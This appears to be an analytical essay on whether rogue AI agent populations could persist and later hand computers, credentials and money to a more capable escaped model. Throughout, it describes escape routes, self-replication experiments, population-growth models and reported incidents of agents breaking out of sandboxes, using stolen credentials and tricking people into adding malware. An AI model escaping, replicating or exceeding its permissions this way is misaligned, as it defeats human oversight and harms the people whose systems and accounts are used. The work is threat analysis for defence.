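# Rogue AI populations as footholds for later, more dangerous actors

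## What the foothold question asks

A rogue AI population is a set of AI agents that keep running and acting without the authority of any developer, owner or operator. An agent is a language model attached to software that lets it act. It plans a step, carries it out, reads the result and then plans the next step. The foothold question is whether a rogue population that does little damage itself could still matter later because of what it holds.

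In a hypothetical case, three hundred AI agents run on cloud accounts stolen from people who have not noticed the extra charges. They commit petty fraud, mostly fake rental listings and refund scams. Banks and hosting companies close some of the accounts every week, but the agents open others, and their number stays about the same. A year later, a far more capable model escapes from a laboratory. It has no money or hardware, and its developer is looking for it. The three hundred agents have working accounts, some cryptocurrency, and false identities with a year of ordinary-looking history. If the escaped model can get hold of these resources, treating the agents as a small fraud problem may have been a serious mistake.

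Each of the three hundred is a *unit*, an active member of the population that can help add more members. Copied files and idle machines don't count, so a tally of stolen accounts would overstate the population. *Persistence* is the population's survival over months or years despite attempts to remove it. A population is at *nuisance level* when it survives but does no more harm than ordinary cybercrime. Its *foothold* is the computer access, money, information or cover it holds that someone else could use. The *later actor* is the more capable escaped model, or the human group, that arrives after the population is established. The *handover* is the transfer of the foothold to that actor by cooperation, sale, seizure or discovery.

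"Rogue" here refers to authority, not motive. *The ‘War Games’ Problem*, an article by a technology law and ethics scholar in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that only humans go rogue, and that software pursuing its objective by every available route is behaving as expected when nobody has specified the limits. That may well be right, but it doesn't affect the case, because the three hundred agents would hold the same accounts whether they had schemed to get them or were still working through a task set by a long-gone owner.

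### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

Parts of the invented case have already happened. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts such activity into four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. The first two have occurred, and Sourbut wrote on 9 October that the other two "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

Breaking in means getting unauthorised access to a system, by technical means or trickery. Human criminals do it every day, and AI models now attempt it too. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol tried to trick real people into adding malware to an open-source software project.

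An agent breaks out when it leaves a test environment meant to contain it. In a famous case from July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed testing ground (a "sandbox") onto the internet, then used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent that has broken out may still be running on its developer's computers, in which case the developer can switch it off.

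In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described how an AI system might escape so fully that nobody could unplug it. The system would contact a cloud provider and find a way to run on hardware outside its developer's control. It would keep running either because it paid for its own service or because the people paying did not know it was there. He said it could spread further by hacking more hardware or finding money. In the invented case, the account holders are the people who pay without knowing.

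Has anyone confirmed a population that sustains itself in this way? In early October Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical. At the end of November, Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorted the year's headlines into four kinds of event:

- agents exploiting weak containment, as at OpenAI and Hugging Face
- misconfigured evaluations, involving Anthropic and the security firm Irregular
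- a "host-trust handoff" problem involving the coding tool Cursor
- a honeypot study by Anthropic, which was a controlled experiment

None of these is a self-sustaining population. But neither piece is a comprehensive survey, and a population that is only a nuisance is about the hardest kind to spot, so such a population is better described as unconfirmed than absent.

### Copying instructions and copying weights

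How an agent spreads and who can stop it depend heavily on what it has to copy to multiply. *Personality self replicators*, an essay from early 2026, illustrates this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became hugely popular from late January of that year. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another are about 50 kilobytes of plain text. They hold its personality and instructions, and further files may hold its history and to-do list. The language model that does the thinking runs elsewhere, and the agent reaches it over the internet.

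Such an agent multiplies by copying its text files to another server and starting a second instance there. In the essay's example, an owner tells her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, it uses her login to rent a server, moves the files across and starts the copy. This is harmless because she asked for it. Copying becomes a problem when the owner has stopped paying attention, or when the copy runs on a system that no human directly controls.

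A model that copies its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, must transfer far more data. The essay's rough figure is a terabyte for a model with 500 billion parameters. A slow home connection of ten megabits per second can upload a megabyte of text in about a second, but would need more than nine days to upload a terabyte. The weights then need hardware powerful enough to run them. An *exfiltrated model* is one whose weights are outside its developer's control and can run elsewhere.

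The agent that copies only instructions is lightweight, but it depends on other people's services. A hosting company can shut down its server, a model provider can refuse its requests, and a payment company can freeze its funds. The agent can respond by switching to another model provider, taking payment in cryptocurrency, or finding a host that is harder to reach. *personality self replicators* describes shutdown as anywhere from simple to very difficult. The most difficult case combines decentralised hosting with an *open-weight model*, one whose published weights anybody with the hardware can run. Somebody also has to notice the agent before it can be shut down, and from outside it looks like any other cloud-hosted program that calls a language model.

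The essay predicts that instruction-copying agents will cause roughly the sort of harm computer viruses do, through scams, phishing, spam and wasted computing power. It describes weight-copying as much more dangerous, because on current designs a model that can do it is capable enough for takeover to be a real risk. It also predicts that instruction-copiers will arrive sooner, because they need less skill, and suggests that they might serve as a rehearsal for the larger threat. The foothold argument adds that the earlier arrivals could end up supplying the later one. In the invented case, the three hundred fraudsters would probably be instruction-copiers and the newcomer an exfiltrated model, but the argument doesn't require this, and the essay predicts that the two kinds will merge as models improve.

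### The argument in five premises

For the three hundred agents to be worth removing on account of the later actor, five things have to be true.

1. A population can persist at nuisance level. Defenders keep removing units, the agents keep replacing them, and neither side finishes the job.
2. The population holds something useful. An account that a bank is about to close is worth little to anybody.
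3. A later actor can obtain it. The newcomer has to learn that the population exists and then win its cooperation, buy what it has, or seize it.
4. The foothold makes a difference that the later actor could not easily make alone. A model able to escape from a well-defended laboratory might be able to steal three hundred accounts of its own in an afternoon.
5. Early removal is cheaper than late removal, and it lasts. It does not last if fresh escapes or deliberate releases keep putting new rogue units on the internet, a process known as *reseeding*.

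Some of these premises are in tension. A population survives by being hard to find (premise 1), but whatever hides it from the police may also hide it from a later actor (premise 3), unless the agents advertise. A more capable later actor could also take over the foothold more easily but would need it less. A human gang with modest skills might gain more from the same three hundred accounts than a highly skilled hacker would, even though the gang could do much less with them.

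Premise 4 is the easiest to skip. Whether a population's money and servers make the next escape more dangerous depends on the foothold's *counterfactual value*, which is how much it raises the later actor's chance of success compared with starting from nothing. If that value is close to zero, removing the population early would do almost nothing to reduce the later danger, even if the population would otherwise have lasted a decade and handed over substantial resources.

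### Three meanings of "decisive"

Even if all five premises hold to some degree, the claim that early removal is "decisive" could mean that it is worth doing, that it is necessary because late removal would fail, or that it is sufficient to prevent the later danger. These claims differ greatly in strength, as some simple arithmetic shows.

Assume that a later actor does arrive. Let $s$ be the chance that the population, left alone, is still there to meet it, and $h$ the chance that a surviving population's foothold changes hands. Let $p_0$ be the later actor's chance of success starting from nothing, and $p_1$ its chance with the foothold. Finally, let $r$ be the chance that early removal holds until that time. Early removal then lowers the later actor's chance of success by

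$$r \times s \times h \times (p_1 - p_0).$$

With the made-up values $s = 0.6$, $h = 0.3$, $p_0 = 0.30$, $p_1 = 0.35$ and $r = 0.5$, the later actor succeeds 30.9% of the time without early removal and about 30.5% of the time with it. If "success" means a catastrophe, a cut of just under half a percentage point could easily justify the effort of chasing three hundred fraudulent accounts. Early removal can therefore be worthwhile even if it leaves nearly all of the danger in place.

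Sufficiency requires much more. Early removal prevents the later danger only if $r$ is close to one, so that removal holds, and $p_0$ is close to zero, so that the later actor fails without help. A claim of sufficiency is therefore as much about the later actor's weakness as about the population.

Early removal is necessary if removal is feasible in the first weeks but hopeless by the time anyone sees a reason to act, or if the handover has already happened by then. *personality self replicators* comes close to saying this. Agents that spread will vary, because any edit to their text files is a mutation, and the variants best at surviving will remain. Defenders may therefore be able to stamp out a young population, "at least for a while", but later removal could be "much more difficult or even impossible". The essay infers this from how replicators behave in general, hedges every step, and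 has no data on agents to support it.

Ordinary malware gives a reason for caution. In 2021, authorities in eight countries jointly seized servers used by the Emotet malware and made arrests, but it was spreading again within a year. Emotet was already several years old by then, so its return could mean that late removal fails, but it could equally mean that removal tends not to last, whenever it happens.

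### Who is worried and who is not

The best-known warning in this area is "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published on 12 September 2026 (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes it at greater length. Citing the Hugging Face attack, Amodei argued that more capable agents could have done catastrophic damage even if they behaved no worse. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet and hold it through a lasting *botnet*, a network of computers that somebody has infected with malware and controls without their owners' knowledge. He put the possible cost at hundreds of billions of dollars.

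Amodei's claim is larger than the foothold argument requires, and it differs in that his swarm is dangerous without any later actor. If he is right, rogue AIs could persist and acquire useful resources on an enormous scale, and the case for removing them early hardly depends on a later actor. Even if he is wrong about the scale, a few hundred agents could still persist.

His critics mostly focused on the Hugging Face example. Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security of the sandboxes was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the episode negligence rather than the work of a super-capable AI. Both are probably right about the cause. Fixing it would help stop agents from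 getting out, but it wouldn't deal with agents already at large. Amodei wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If carelessness is that common, reseeding is more likely, so the critics' diagnosis may even strengthen that part of the worry.

In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), security professionals disagreed about the botnet prediction. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought a takeover of the whole internet was nearly impossible because it is made up of so many different networks, and asked what "take over" meant in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea far-fetched and said its proponents do not show how the concept would become reality. His criticism is fair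 and also applies to the foothold argument, which is a good reason to examine that argument one premise at a time.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, includes agent populations that replicate and capture shared infrastructure among the failures it covers. But it assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents in any interaction, so a population in which no agent has an owner is at the edge of its scope.

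The most useful objections concern resources. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that self-replication is unrealistic because the smartest current models need massive data centres, and little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. That is a serious obstacle to a frontier model copying its own weights, but it hardly affects agents that carry a few text files and rent access to the model.

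Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, raised an objection to Sabin that applies to both kinds. An ordinary botnet costs little to run once its machines are infected, while an AI swarm constantly needs a model and computing power. If it uses a commercial model, the provider can monitor it and cut it off. If it uses an open-weight model, somebody still has to pay for the computing. "Either way it's a clear leash we've never had on a botnet," Lee said. These constraints are weaker where the computing is stolen, and some attackers have already avoided commercial controls. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence has described malicious users moving to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. Even so, running costs limit how large a rogue population can get. They would not necessarily eliminate a small population, which is all premise 1 requires.

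## When a rogue population lasts without growing

The three hundred agents in the invented case lose accounts every week, open others, and end the year with their numbers about where they started. This is premise 1, and it needs explaining. A population grows if agents replace themselves faster than banks and hosting companies remove them, and dies out if they replace themselves more slowly. If it stays level for a year, there must be some reason the two rates match.

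### Paying the bills and outrunning removal

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give two conditions for an AI agent to keep itself going with no human sponsor. One is about money. Over a day, a week or some other chosen period, the agent's expected revenue $R$ has to cover its operating cost:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \ge C_{\text{op}}.$$

The cost of running an agent includes the language model, outside tools, servers, storage, and transaction fees. It also includes failed attempts, which add up for an agent that needs five tries to finish a job. Qu and colleagues mention a cheap configuration that costs about a dollar an hour, or about $168 a week for one agent running around the clock. There is little evidence yet that agents can reliably earn that much.

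An agent with a full wallet can still vanish in a minute if it runs on a single rented server. The other condition is therefore about replacement. New instances have to start up faster than defenders take old ones down:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}.$$

When this holds, the lineage survives even though each copy in it may be short-lived.

An agent running on a stolen cloud account pays nothing for its server, so it can meet the revenue condition with almost no income. But the account holder gets the bill and closes the account when she notices it, which makes the replacement condition harder to meet.

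The replacement condition is also a problem for premise 1, because a population that met it every week would grow every week. Qu and colleagues do not propose a mechanism that would keep the two rates equal, since they are asking whether an agent could last at all. They acknowledge that agents compound small errors over long jobs and can lose abilities when they modify themselves, and that no comprehensive benchmark compares what an agent earns with what it spends.

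### The critical population size

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapt a population equation from ecology to work out when a group of AI agents would take off. They begin with units that work alone. In each interval, every unit makes one attempt to add more units, for instance by getting hold of computing power or by recruiting an AI system that is already running. The attempt succeeds with probability $q$, and a success adds $\kappa$ units on average. Over the same interval the population loses a fraction $\mu$ of its members to shutdowns, expired credentials and exhausted budgets. With $N$ units, the expected change per interval is

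$$N(\kappa q - \mu).$$

Whether the population grows depends only on whether the success rate $q$ is greater than $\mu/\kappa$. If a success adds one unit and a fifth of the units disappear each week, the break-even success rate is 20%. At 19%, a population of ten units and a population of ten thousand would both shrink.

Cooperation makes size matter. Crawley and Tanaka now have all the units work on one shared attempt, which succeeds with probability $p(N)$. A success adds $\kappa$ units for every existing member, so the expected change per interval becomes

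$$N[\kappa p(N) - \mu].$$

To find out how $p$ rises with $N$, they treat the attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions, many of which lead nowhere. Three assumptions do the work:

- Searching one level deeper solves a fixed share of the cases that were still failing, so the chance of failure falls exponentially with depth.
- Each level has several times as many paths as the one above it, so depth increases only with the logarithm of the work done.
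- Units search different branches and share what they find, so the work done is proportional to $N$.

Together these make the chance of failure a power law in population size. If $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate at some reference size $N_{\text{ref}}$, then

$$1 - p(N) = (1 - p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{N}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta}.$$

The exponent $\beta$ is the "collaboration gain". Doubling the population multiplies the chance of failure by $2^{-\beta}$, so extra units help more when $\beta$ is higher.

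The *critical population size* is the size above which a population grows and below which it shrinks, other conditions being equal. It is the $N$ at which $p(N)$ reaches the break-even rate $p_{\text{crit}} = \mu/\kappa$. The solution is simplest in terms of failure. If $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the chance of failure at the reference size and $f_{\text{crit}}$ the chance of failure at break-even, then

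$$N_{\text{crit}} = N_{\text{ref}} \times \left(\frac{f_{\text{ref}}}{f_{\text{crit}}}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In their example, 16 units succeed 10% of the time, the break-even rate is 20% and the collaboration gain is 0.035:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = 16 \times \left(\frac{0.90}{0.80}\right)^{1/0.035} \approx 463.$$

Cooperation helps only a little here. Each doubling of the population lowers the chance of failure by about 2.4%, so success creeps up from 10% at 16 units to 12.2% at 32, 18.3% at 256 and 20.3% at 512. Because the curve is so flat, a small change in skill moves the crossing point a long way. If 16 units succeeded 15% of the time, the critical size would be

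$$16 \times \left(\frac{0.85}{0.80}\right)^{1/0.035} \approx 90.$$

Five percentage points, which a new model release could plausibly bring, cut the critical size by about four fifths.

The collaboration gain matters just as much, and nobody knows its value for this kind of task. Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to results that OpenAI published for 1, 4 and 16 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of writing working exploits for known software flaws. They got values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning effort the model used. With the rest of the example unchanged, the critical size is roughly 1,780 at the lowest value and 88 at the highest. Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a consistency check, because each rests on three data points and writing an exploit is only one part of adding a unit.

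They also tried other assumptions about how much useful work a larger group gets done.

| Useful work as units join | When the population grows |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to the number of units | Above about 463 |
| Rises more slowly (as the 0.72 power) | Above about 1,714 |
| Levels off, on a scale of 1,500 units | Above about 550 |
| Peaks at 1,500 units, then falls | Only between about 761 and 2,610 |

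All of these versions assume that the mix of units stays the same as the population changes, that the fraction lost doesn't depend on the population's size, and that computers and credentials never run short. Crawley and Tanaka call the model a toy theory and do not claim to have measured any real population, or to know whether one is near a threshold. They advise AI laboratories to test progressively larger groups of agents in controlled environments. A test in which 16 agents fail to multiply is little evidence of what 500 would do, and OpenAI has already run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem.

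### What could hold a population steady

At exactly 463 units, the population in the example neither grows nor shrinks, but this balance is unstable. If the population loses a few units, cooperation gets slightly worse and it loses more, while if it gains a few, it keeps growing. The basic model has no stable small population, which is a problem for anyone using it to support premise 1.

A population can take a long time to die out, though. Suppose a successful attempt adds one unit per member, a fifth of the units disappear each week, and the other numbers are as in the example. Three hundred agents would shrink by only about 1% in the first week. They would take about 34 weeks to halve, and about 70 would be left after a year. These are averages, and a shared attempt either succeeds or fails, so a run of bad luck could end the group much sooner. Still, a later actor who arrived after a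 year might well find some agents left, so a slowly shrinking population may support the foothold argument as well as a stable one.

The simplest way to get a level population is reseeding. Suppose that the units cannot add members at all, but that ten new ones arrive from outside every week, while defenders remove 20% of the population. Arrivals match losses when

$$10 = 0.20 \times N, \quad \text{so} \quad N = 50.$$

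If ten units arrive each week and 20% of the population is removed, the population moves towards 50. A population of 30 would grow because it loses only six units a week, while one of 80 would shrink because it loses sixteen. A population emptied by a takedown would also return towards 50. Doubling the removal rate to 40% would halve the population to 25, but only stopping the arrivals would bring it to zero. Such a population could last for years even if every agent in it failed every test of self-replication.

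Reseeding is more worrying when the units can also multiply. Crawley and Tanaka's equation has no term for arrivals, but one is easy to add. Under the same weekly assumptions as before, four arrivals a week hold the population at about 78. With five a week, losses no longer balance gains at any size, so the population eventually passes 463 and can then grow without further arrivals. With ten a week, it reaches 463 in about 70 weeks, whereas it settled at 50 when the units could not multiply. For much of that time, someone counting the agents might reasonably conclude that they were a contained nuisance.

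A population can also stay level if its loss rate rises with its size. For example, if each unit adds an average of 0.15 units a week, and the weekly loss is 5% plus one percentage point for every ten units in the population, the population grows at 50 units, where the loss is 10%, and shrinks at 200, where the loss is 25%. It settles at 100, where losses equal additions. This could happen if more fraud led to more complaints, and so to more investigators. Crawley and Tanaka suggest a rising risk of detection as a natural extension of their model.

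It is unclear whether defenders respond like that, and the opposite is easy to imagine. A fraud team with a fixed staff might be able to close 60 accounts a week, however many there are. That would be a 20% loss for a population of 300 agents but only 10% for one of 600. When removal capacity is fixed, the proportion lost falls as the population grows, so a group that starts adding agents slightly faster than the team removes them will keep doing so.

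A population can also last without growing if its agents get in each other's way. In the last row of the table, such a population grows between 761 and 2,610 units and shrinks above that, so 2,610 is a stable size. This happens only if the agents can't avoid the congestion. If they could split into independent groups or leave some members idle, useful work would level off instead of falling, and the upper limit would disappear.

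### Roaches of the internet

Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents are AI systems that could run sophisticated hacking campaigns for weeks or months without supervision. Analysts who study them use the name "roaches of the internet" for a rogue population that outside pressure keeps at a steady size. In their scenario, published in March 2026, such agents get loose and try to multiply. The agents overrun poorly protected computing clusters, but the authorities keep beating them back, much as police do with cybercriminals, and the agents persist without ever taking over.

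The comparison with cybercriminals is a good one, but it supports two explanations. Police pressure may keep cybercrime in check, but cybercrime also persists because new people take it up every year, which is reseeding. The analysts are not certain the scenario would get even this far, because there may be too little unprotected computing power for rogue agents to run on, or other agents may get to it first. The analysts also expect early rogue agents to have trouble covering their costs, and perhaps to die out before doing much damage.

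They also doubt that an agent that went rogue would stay rogue. Ordinary malware follows the same code until somebody disables it, but an AI agent's objectives aren't rigidly coded and could drift over months. To remain a threat, the agent would have to resist both that drift and its developer's attempts to regain control. It would also have to lack a working off switch like those that stopped the WannaCry worm and the Mozi botnet.

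In the population equation, goal drift is an extra loss. If 5% of the units in the reseeding example drifted into harmless pursuits each week, on top of the 20% that defenders remove, the population would settle at 40 instead of 50. This effect is modest, and the selection that *personality self replicators* describes works against it, because agents that keep copying themselves leave many more descendants than those that drift. The analysts acknowledge that agents could also drift towards greater harm. An agent that only writes poetry on a stolen server no longer counts as a unit, but somebody else could still find and use the server.

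Two developments could upset the balance in the roaches scenario. One is a way for AI systems to keep learning efficiently after release. Training a frontier model from scratch takes the resources of a large AI company, which rogue agents are unlikely to have, but agents that learned efficiently could improve, gain more resources and improve again. Defenders might use the same methods to keep up. The other is protection from corrupt officials or militias in a weak state, who might shelter the agents' computers in return for money, as militias in Myanmar protect scam centres. This would sharply reduce the agents' losses, but the analysts call it highly speculative. The agents would need to be excellent negotiators, and they might have to pose as human criminals or find human partners. They would also have to withstand major powers that wanted to seize or destroy them.

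### What experiments have measured

The early evidence covered the steps of self-replication separately. RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark, tested obtaining resources, copying out model weights, deploying onto new computers and persisting there, but never required a model to do all of these in one go. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families. A task counts as passed if any one of ten attempts works, so an agent that fails about 93% of its attempts could still score 50%.

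Air and colleagues, at the nonprofit Palisade Research, tested hacking and self-replication together. In each run, an agent on one machine had to break into a second machine, copy a model and the software that runs it onto that machine, and get the copy to answer requests. The open-weight models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not copy theirs, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model.

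| Model | Working copies / runs without a refusal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 / 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 / 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 0 / 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 / 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 / 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 / 48 | 33% |

The jump from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took nine months. The rates exclude runs in which the model refused, which raises some of them considerably. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and its success rate over all runs was 7%.

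Copies could make further copies. When the researchers started a new run from a machine that an agent had set up, the success rate was 9%, and at the next step it was 6%, again without refusals. In a separate demonstration, they gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt, then left it alone. It spread through a chain of four rented machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers ended the run while the last copy was still working.

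At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to replace itself. A successful replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so in principle a copy could make that many attempts within a day. But it would have to find 17 machines with enough graphics processors (GPUs) to run the model, and Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers of this kind is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. They didn't test this step. They named the target in the prompt, planted a single easy flaw in it, left login details where a successful intruder could get them, and installed no defences. They also told the agents to replicate, so the study measures ability, not whether an agent would try this on its own. They note that the UK's AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations.

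Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" in comments that Futurism reported. He thought sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new host would be far too conspicuous. He is probably right about ordinary office networks, but the machines that can run these models are mostly AI servers, and Air and colleagues point out that large model transfers are routine there.

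A University of Toronto group tested a larger population in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). They built a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by copying itself, and used an open-weight model to work out how to attack each target. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average, the worm copied itself to 20.4 of them, and the longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

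The worm's success depended more on repeated attempts than on skill. Only 44% of its attempts to take control of a machine worked, but other copies retried the machines that were difficult to take over, and the copies shared any passwords they found. Crawley and Tanaka have this sort of cooperation in mind, although Guan and colleagues did not vary the number of starting agents to measure how much it helped. Once a copy controlled a machine, it replicated there 88% of the time, using tools the researchers had built for the purpose.

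The worm's population grew roughly in a straight line and then slowed as the easy targets ran out, whereas the equation gives exponential growth when there are no losses and additions per unit are constant. A network of 33 machines is too small to be conclusive, but the result suggests that a real population might level off because it had used up the machines it could break into. New flaws would then make more machines vulnerable. The worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with flaws made public after the model's training had ended, because the researchers had given it access to the published advisories.

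As in the Palisade study, the researchers built the worm to spread and planted at least one flaw in every machine. In the main runs, they also supplied the worm's reasoning from a shared pool of GPUs. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured GPU machine in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The worm has no single point of failure, as Guan and colleagues say, because copies that lose one GPU machine switch to another. But most machines in the network had no GPU, and copies on those machines could not have kept running the model if defenders had found all the machines that did.

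For premise 1, the most important limit is that neither study had any defenders to close accounts, clean machines or block transfers. In the population equation, the researchers measured additions and set losses to zero, so their results cannot show whether a population would die out, level off or grow rapidly while people were trying to remove it.

### Smaller models and faster copying

Anthropic published newer tests in October 2026. According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual tasks in self-replication but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic demonstrated replication across a simplified test network and suggested that such models could run on cheap internet-connected devices. If so, the shortage of GPU servers would be much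 less of an obstacle. The company said small models could have the necessary abilities by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

Later copies also learned from earlier ones. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* describes a test in which instances of Qwen3.5-9B read notes left by earlier instances. By the fifth generation, the success rate had risen from 45% to 84%. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, such a gain lowers the critical size even if nobody releases a better AI model, so a population too small to grow in January might be large enough by June.

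Geo News reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the work an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". He said running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it reasonable to consider that AI models might spread on their own, but said nobody yet knows how likely that is.

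Anthropic estimated that such a population would at first take about a day to double, as Digital Trends reports. To keep its size constant, defenders would have to remove half of it every day. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 figure from the security firm Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite, and in that time one unit could become about a thousand. A population that doubled daily would be unlikely to stay at nuisance level for a year, because defenders would catch it while it was small, or it would outgrow them, or it would run out of machines. Premise 1 better fits agents that copy themselves slowly or not at all and depend on a trickle of new escapes.

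## Computers and access as a foothold

A population that survives for a year is useful to a later actor only if it holds something valuable, which is premise 2. The three hundred agents in the invented case run on stolen cloud accounts, which vary widely in what they allow. One account might let the agents rent a server full of graphics processors, while another might let them do little more than forward web traffic. This section therefore separates four kinds of asset.

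| Asset | How long it tends to last | How it changes hands | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that can run a large model | Hours to weeks on a stolen account, longer if somebody pays the rent | Slowly, because the newcomer must copy in its weights and set them up | An exfiltrated model, or people who want a model that nobody monitors |
| Ordinary machines that relay traffic or store data | Weeks or months each, and easy to replace | Easily, by installing the newcomer's software | Spammers, fraudsters, anyone hiding where an attack comes from |
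| Stolen credentials | Minutes to months, until somebody cancels them | Instantly, by copying a line of text | Almost anyone |
| Standing access inside organisations | Weeks or months, occasionally more than a year | With some work, because the newcomer has to learn the network | Ransomware gangs and spies |

The lifetimes are rough guesses based on human crime, since nobody has measured them for a rogue AI population. One asset can also be used to get another. A stolen cloud credential may let its holder start new GPU machines, and an intruder with ongoing access to a company's systems can often collect more credentials there.

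### Why most infected devices cannot run a frontier model

A language model's weights have to sit in fast memory while it runs, because the computer reads from them for every token (roughly a short word) that it produces. With $P$ parameters stored at $b$ bytes each, the weights take up

$$M = P \times b.$$

Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model that Alibaba released in 2025, has 480 billion parameters and normally stores each one in two bytes:

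$$480 \text{ billion} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 960 \text{ GB}.$$

The model uses only about 35 billion of its parameters for each token. This saves a great deal of computation but very little memory, because the selection changes from token to token and the other parameters have to stay loaded.

Engineers can shrink the weights by rounding each parameter to fit in one byte or half a byte, with some loss of quality. The next table gives the smallest number of devices whose combined memory would hold the weights. It doesn't count the memory needed for the text the model is working on, so the real numbers would be higher.

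| Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | Home computers (16 GB) | Gaming cards (32 GB) | Data-centre GPUs (80 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 960 GB | 60 | 30 | 12 |
| 1 | 480 GB | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 240 GB | 15 | 8 | 3 |

A common type of AI server has eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in total, so it could run the one-byte version with 160 GB to spare. A home computer has far too little memory, even with an expensive gaming card. Many of the devices in botnets have far less still, and home routers and cameras often have under a gigabyte.

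The strongest models may be larger still, though their developers don't publish the sizes. The "roaches" scenario forecasts that the first models able to run long hacking campaigns on their own will have 1 to 10 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fill the memory of 13 to 125 data-centre GPUs.

A botnet could in principle split a model across many machines, each holding a slice of the weights. Every token would then have to pass through all the slices in turn. With 30 gaming computers and an assumed delay of 40 milliseconds between one and the next, a token would take at least 1.2 seconds, and a 1,000-token answer about 20 minutes. The machines could work on several answers at once, so their total output might be reasonable, but each agent would be very slow. If an owner switched off one of the computers, the model would stop working unless another machine held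 the same slice. There has been only limited theoretical work on running AI across a botnet.

An ordinary laptop could run a small model such as Qwen3.5-9B, the model in Anthropic's test of copies that learn from earlier copies, which needs 4.5 GB of memory at half a byte per parameter. Anthropic's suggestion that models of up to 30 billion parameters could run on cheap connected devices looks optimistic for the largest of these models. A 30-billion-parameter model needs 15 GB even at half a byte per parameter, and a cheap television might have 2 or 3 GB.

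Home computers can also run increasingly capable models. Epoch AI, a research institute, has found that a single gaming graphics card can run models about as good as the best models of six to twelve months earlier. But the later actor matters because it is more capable than the rogue AIs already loose, so hardware that can only run last year's best models is not enough. An escaped model could train a smaller model to imitate it and run that on home computers, which would give it many weaker helpers, but it would still need more powerful hardware for itself.

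A population of small agents spread over ten thousand laptops and routers could give a frontier model many routes for its traffic, but no machines that could run it. The exception would be a population with credentials to start GPU machines in someone else's cloud.

Human intruders have already done this. @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約*, a Japanese article on a Google report of 8 September 2026, describes one who got into a company's cloud with an access token that a developer had exposed by mistake. The intruder set up a private AI system there, requested a larger GPU quota, and kept several large machines running at the company's expense. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) covers the same report and describes an intruder who broke into a company's cloud and then assembled a team of AI agents. The agents stole thousands of credentials in under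 six hours, and they troubleshot problems and changed network addresses without an operator.

Criminal and state-linked groups have also been breaking into companies' cloud servers to run their own models, according to John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group. He said one case involved a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States. His comments appear in LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the Financial Times.

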